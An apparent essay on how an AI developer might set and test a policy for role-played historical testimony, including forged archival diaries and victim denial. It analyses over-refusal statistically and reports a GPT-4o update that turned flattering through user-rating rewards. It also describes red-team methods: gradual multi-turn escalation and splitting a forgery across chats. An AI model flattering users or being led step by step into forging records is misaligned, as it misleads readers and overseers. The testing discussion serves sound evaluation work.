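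A forger can also delete the line, so it protects only against accidents by honest people, such as the pupil's post, and the developer should not claim more for it. The policy also relies on judgment, so a model may treat two similar requests differently. Someone who learns that "for a novel" gets better results will say it whether or not they are writing one.

Anyone with a suitable computer can avoid all three policies by running a freely downloadable model. The people most determined to deceive are the most likely to do this, so strict refusals disproportionately affect everyone else. This is a good reason not to count on a model policy to stop forgers, but a policy is still worth having because many page owners use whatever chatbot is convenient, and a company is responsible for what its own product writes.

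On balance, the conditional policy is the best of the three. It is somewhat less predictable, but it lets teachers and novelists work, and a developer can partly offset the lost predictability by stating the conditions precisely.

### What the model should look at

The policy should give the most weight to signs that a text is meant to pass as a real record. The diary is an ordinary literary form, but a stamp, a catalogue number or a note about who found the notebook gives readers a reason to believe the notebook exists. Some novels include invented documents, so the model should not simply refuse. It can set the archive in a fictional town or leave out the catalogue number.

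The model should not write testimony in which a victim denies or distorts what happened. If a murdered woman says that nobody harmed her, her authority as a witness makes the denial more credible. But real perpetrators often lied, so a guard who claims that he saw nothing is realistic, and the model can follow his speech with a short account of what he would have seen. The rule should also cover subtler distortions that insult no group, such as the full barns.

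It matters whether the speaker is real, because anything the model writes for a real person could later be quoted as that person's own words. An invented miller can say anything a miller might have said. If a public figure left speeches and letters, the model can quote those and mark the rest as invented, but for a private person it usually has nothing to quote.

Living descendants are harder for a model to identify. As a rough guide, the model should take more care with a named private person who died within the past hundred years, because that person may well have living children or grandchildren. A relative has a better claim to request such testimony than a stranger does, although other relatives may disagree.

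Role-played testimony about an atrocity calls for more care than testimony about everyday life, but the subject alone should not decide how a model responds. Everyday memories can matter too. For example, an invented villager's account of which family farmed a certain field in 1950 could turn up as evidence in a land dispute.

A stated purpose deserves less weight than it usually gets, because the model cannot check it. It deserves more when the rest of the conversation supports it, for example when a novelist has spent an hour discussing her plot. A stated purpose that counts against the user, such as fooling an archive, is much more believable, because hardly anyone would claim it falsely.

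The number of testimonies a user generates is difficult to judge from a single chat. Someone can ask for 500 at once or ask for one in each of 500 chats, and in the second case each chat contains only one request. The developer therefore has to count testimonies per user account, with some allowance for publishers and schools. The count should include rewordings, since they can pass for separate sources.

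### Eight requests

The table applies the three policies to eight requests. The reasons explain the conditional policy's answer.

| Request | Allow as fiction | Refuse for atrocities | Allow with conditions | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher wants a medieval miller to answer a class's questions | Write it | Write it | Write it and say once that he is invented | Invented speaker, everyday life, no close relatives alive |
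| A novelist wants a chapter told by an invented camp prisoner | Write it | Refuse | Write it, with a line saying that the narrator is invented | The finished book will show that it is a novel |
| A user wants an "undiscovered diary" from a ghetto, with an archive number | Write it | Refuse | Write the diary without the number, or use a plainly fictional archive | The number helps the diary pass as a record |
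| A website owner wants 500 survivor accounts | Write them unless he says he will present them as real | Refuse | Refuse, and offer to help him link to genuine testimony | So many accounts would swamp real ones, and few websites need them |
| A user wants a named Holocaust victim to deny the murders | Refuse if the rule on hateful content applies | Refuse | Refuse, and offer to explain what happened | Denial in the voice of a real victim |
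| A woman wants her great-grandfather, a farmhand, to describe emigrating in 1912 | Write it | Write it | Write it from facts she supplies and mark what is invented | Real speaker, but a relative is asking about ordinary life |
| A teacher wants a camp guard's excuses for a lesson on propaganda | Write it | Refuse | Write it, then list what the guard leaves out | A perpetrator's lies are part of the subject |
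| A page owner wants a moving memory from "Marta", a survivor | Write it | Refuse | Write it only if the first sentence calls her fictional | Readers of the page would otherwise think she existed |

The policies agree about the miller and the emigrant, so a developer could allow such requests immediately. They disagree most about the diary. Under OpenAI's October 2025 rules, a model would probably write it with the catalogue number, since nothing the user has said suggests bad intentions. The conditional policy gives a novelist nearly everything she wants but leaves a forger to add the number himself. Adding it is easy, so the gain is small, but at least the model won't have invented a number that an archivist then spends two hours looking for.

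Refusing to write the 500 accounts could hurt researchers. A researcher testing whether AI detectors work on translated testimony needs hundreds of synthetic examples. A model cannot distinguish this researcher from a website owner who gives the same explanation, but the company can if it asks for a name, an institution and a plan for storing the texts. OpenAI already grants some partners case-by-case exceptions to its usage policies, and a scheme for historians could work the same way.

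The page owner may also delete the sentence that calls Marta fictional. He would then be knowingly deceiving his readers, and the company would have clearer grounds for closing his account if it found out.

### Deciding which parts users can change

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which no user can override, from defaults, which apply until somebody asks for something else. Users can change the truthfulness default only by explicit instruction, so that the model does not drift from it unnoticed. A policy on testimony could use the same division.

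As defaults, the model would:

- write invented first-person accounts for fiction, teaching and private use
- tell the user that the speaker is invented, and include this in the text
- mark any words it invents for a real person

As hard rules, it would never:

- make an account look like a genuine record, except in a plainly fictional setting
- have a real victim deny or excuse the crime
- produce accounts in bulk for publication as real testimony

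A novelist could therefore ask for a chapter without the line about the narrator, and a classroom software company could replace that line with its own label. Neither could enable the catalogue numbers. The most debatable default is to mark words invented for real people. A playwright may reasonably want an unmarked monologue for Queen Victoria, but a user who asks for an unmarked statement by Hanna should not get it. The developer could make marking a hard rule for private people who died in the past century.

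OpenAI also recommends adding examples that show one acceptable and one unacceptable answer to a difficult request. The diary would be a good choice because it involves most of the factors. An example about the miller would teach the model little, since almost nobody would object to him.

### Measuring failures and wrongful refusals

A model may not follow a published rule. OpenAI usually writes its Model Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do, and acknowledges that training can teach behaviour that conflicts with it. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models from six developers, describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although the Model Spec discouraged flattery. One cause was an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training on such ratings could also teach a model to drop the notice that role-played testimony is invented,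 because users may give a moving story a thumbs-up and mark down one interrupted by a notice.

OpenAI has released Model Spec Evals, a set of tests that covers as many of the company's rules as possible with a small number of examples. This is useful for spotting a rule that a model ignores altogether. A rule on testimony would need many more examples, because violations may be rare and depend on small details.

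A good test would use pairs of requests that differ in one respect. In one pair, the first request might ask for a ghetto diary and the second for the same diary with a catalogue number. If the model answers both alike, it has not learned the rule about records. Other pairs could change only the speaker, from invented to real, or the event, from Auschwitz to a small camp. Testers should repeat the pairs in several languages, since older chatbots added more false claims in Ukrainian than in English when discussing atrocities. They could take events from the revisionism benchmark described earlier and write first-person requests about them.

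Testers have to count wrongful refusals as well as failures. A model that refuses everything never writes a forged diary, and it would look perfect if they counted only failures. Suppose a million people ask for role-played testimony, 10,000 of them with requests that the model should refuse. If it refuses 95 percent of those and 5 percent of the acceptable ones, the result is:

Correct refusals: 10,000 × 0.95 = 9,500

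Wrongful refusals: 990,000 × 0.05 = 49,500

About 84 percent of the refusals would go to teachers, novelists and other people with acceptable requests, because there are so many of them that refusing even 5 percent of their requests adds up. That rate is also hard to measure precisely. If a model refuses 15 of 300 acceptable requests, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3 to 8 percent.

Some failures fall between the two. A model may agree to write the prisoner's chapter but make it too bland for the novelist to use, or it may add a disclaimer to every answer the miller gives. Teachers and novelists should rate a sample of the answers for usefulness, without knowing which version of the model wrote them. Historians should check for distortion, since an AI judge may fail to detect that a guard's excuse is one deniers commonly use.

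### Testing long conversations

Most tests consist of one request and one answer, but role-play can go on for hours. As it continues, more of the conversation is in the character's voice, and the user's original purpose lies further back.

A tester might ask the model to play a miller near Strasbourg in 1348 and start with questions about flour prices. Ten questions later, the plague is approaching. After twenty, the tester asks what the miller saw in February 1349, when townspeople murdered the city's Jews, whom they blamed for the plague. The tester then asks the miller to say that the killings never happened, and finally asks for the whole conversation as a chronicle with a shelf mark from a real library. Each step is small, and the model would probably have refused the last request if it had come first.

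Even a low failure rate adds up. If a model has a 1 percent chance of breaking the rule in each answer, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 50 answers is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

Failures in different answers are probably not independent, because a model that has broken a rule once may keep breaking it. Testers should therefore report the share of conversations that contain a failure, as well as the share of answers that fail.

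They should also try splitting a forbidden request into harmless parts. A user can ask for the diary in one chat, a description of old library stamps in another, and a letter from the supposed finder in a third, without any single answer breaking the rule. If the finished forgery is convincing, the developer needs checks that look across an account's conversations. Those checks raise privacy questions that a rule for one chat doesn't.

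### Checking whether the mark survives copying

A notice that the speaker is invented helps strangers only if it is still there when they read the text. Testers can check this by reusing the model's answers as people do. They can paste a whole answer into a post, quote a passage from the middle, take a screenshot, translate the text, and have another model reword it. Then they can show the results to readers who have not seen the chat and ask them whether the speaker was real. Searching the copies for the notice would not be enough, since readers may overlook or misunderstand it.

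The position of the notice makes a large difference. Suppose an account has 20 sentences, the first of which says that the speaker is invented, and someone quotes three sentences in a row. There are 18 such passages, and only one includes the notice:

1/18 ≈ 6%

Repeating it in every fifth sentence would put it in 10 of the 18 passages, but few people would want to read the result. A class might accept a compromise in which the miller occasionally mentions that pupils and a computer made him up, but this would ruin a novel.

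A less intrusive method is to set the account in an invented village, whose name would probably survive translation and rewording. A historian who looked up the village would find nothing and become suspicious. However, the name could enter a search index as the site of a massacre, and another chatbot might repeat the claim. This method suits a clearly labelled school exercise better than a story about a little-known camp.

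A user who wants to remove a mark can always do so. The test should therefore report results for ordinary copying separately from results for deliberate removal. Otherwise, a poor score on deliberate removal will make a useful notice look worthless.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the testers send 300 requests that the model should refuse, and it refuses every one. If its true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of this result would be:

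0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

That is unlikely but not very unlikely. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, 300 trials without a failure rule out only rates above about 1 percent. If users sent a million such requests, a rate just below that would still produce nearly 10,000 failures. The highest rate that remains plausible is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials:

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible rate | Failures in a million such requests |
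|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The true rate may be far lower, since the table shows only which rates the trials can rule out. Its figures hold only if the trials resemble what users will send. Running one request 300 times shows very little about how the model handles others. Three hundred requests by the same tester may share a style that forgers do not use, so the developer should add real requests, with personal details removed, and pay outsiders to look for wording that gets through.

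Errors by the judge weaken the result further. If an AI judge catches only 90 percent of failures and finds none in 300 trials, the true failure rate could still be about 1.1 percent. A judge that always misses one type of failure is more dangerous, because no number of trials will reveal it.

Larger tests are affordable. At $10 per million tokens, 30,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $300, but people would need 1,000 hours to read them at two minutes each. A developer could have an AI judge read all of them and historians read 1,000 chosen at random, which would take the historians about 33 hours. If the historians found no failures that the judge had missed, the judge could still be missing failures in as many as 0.3 percent of the answers.
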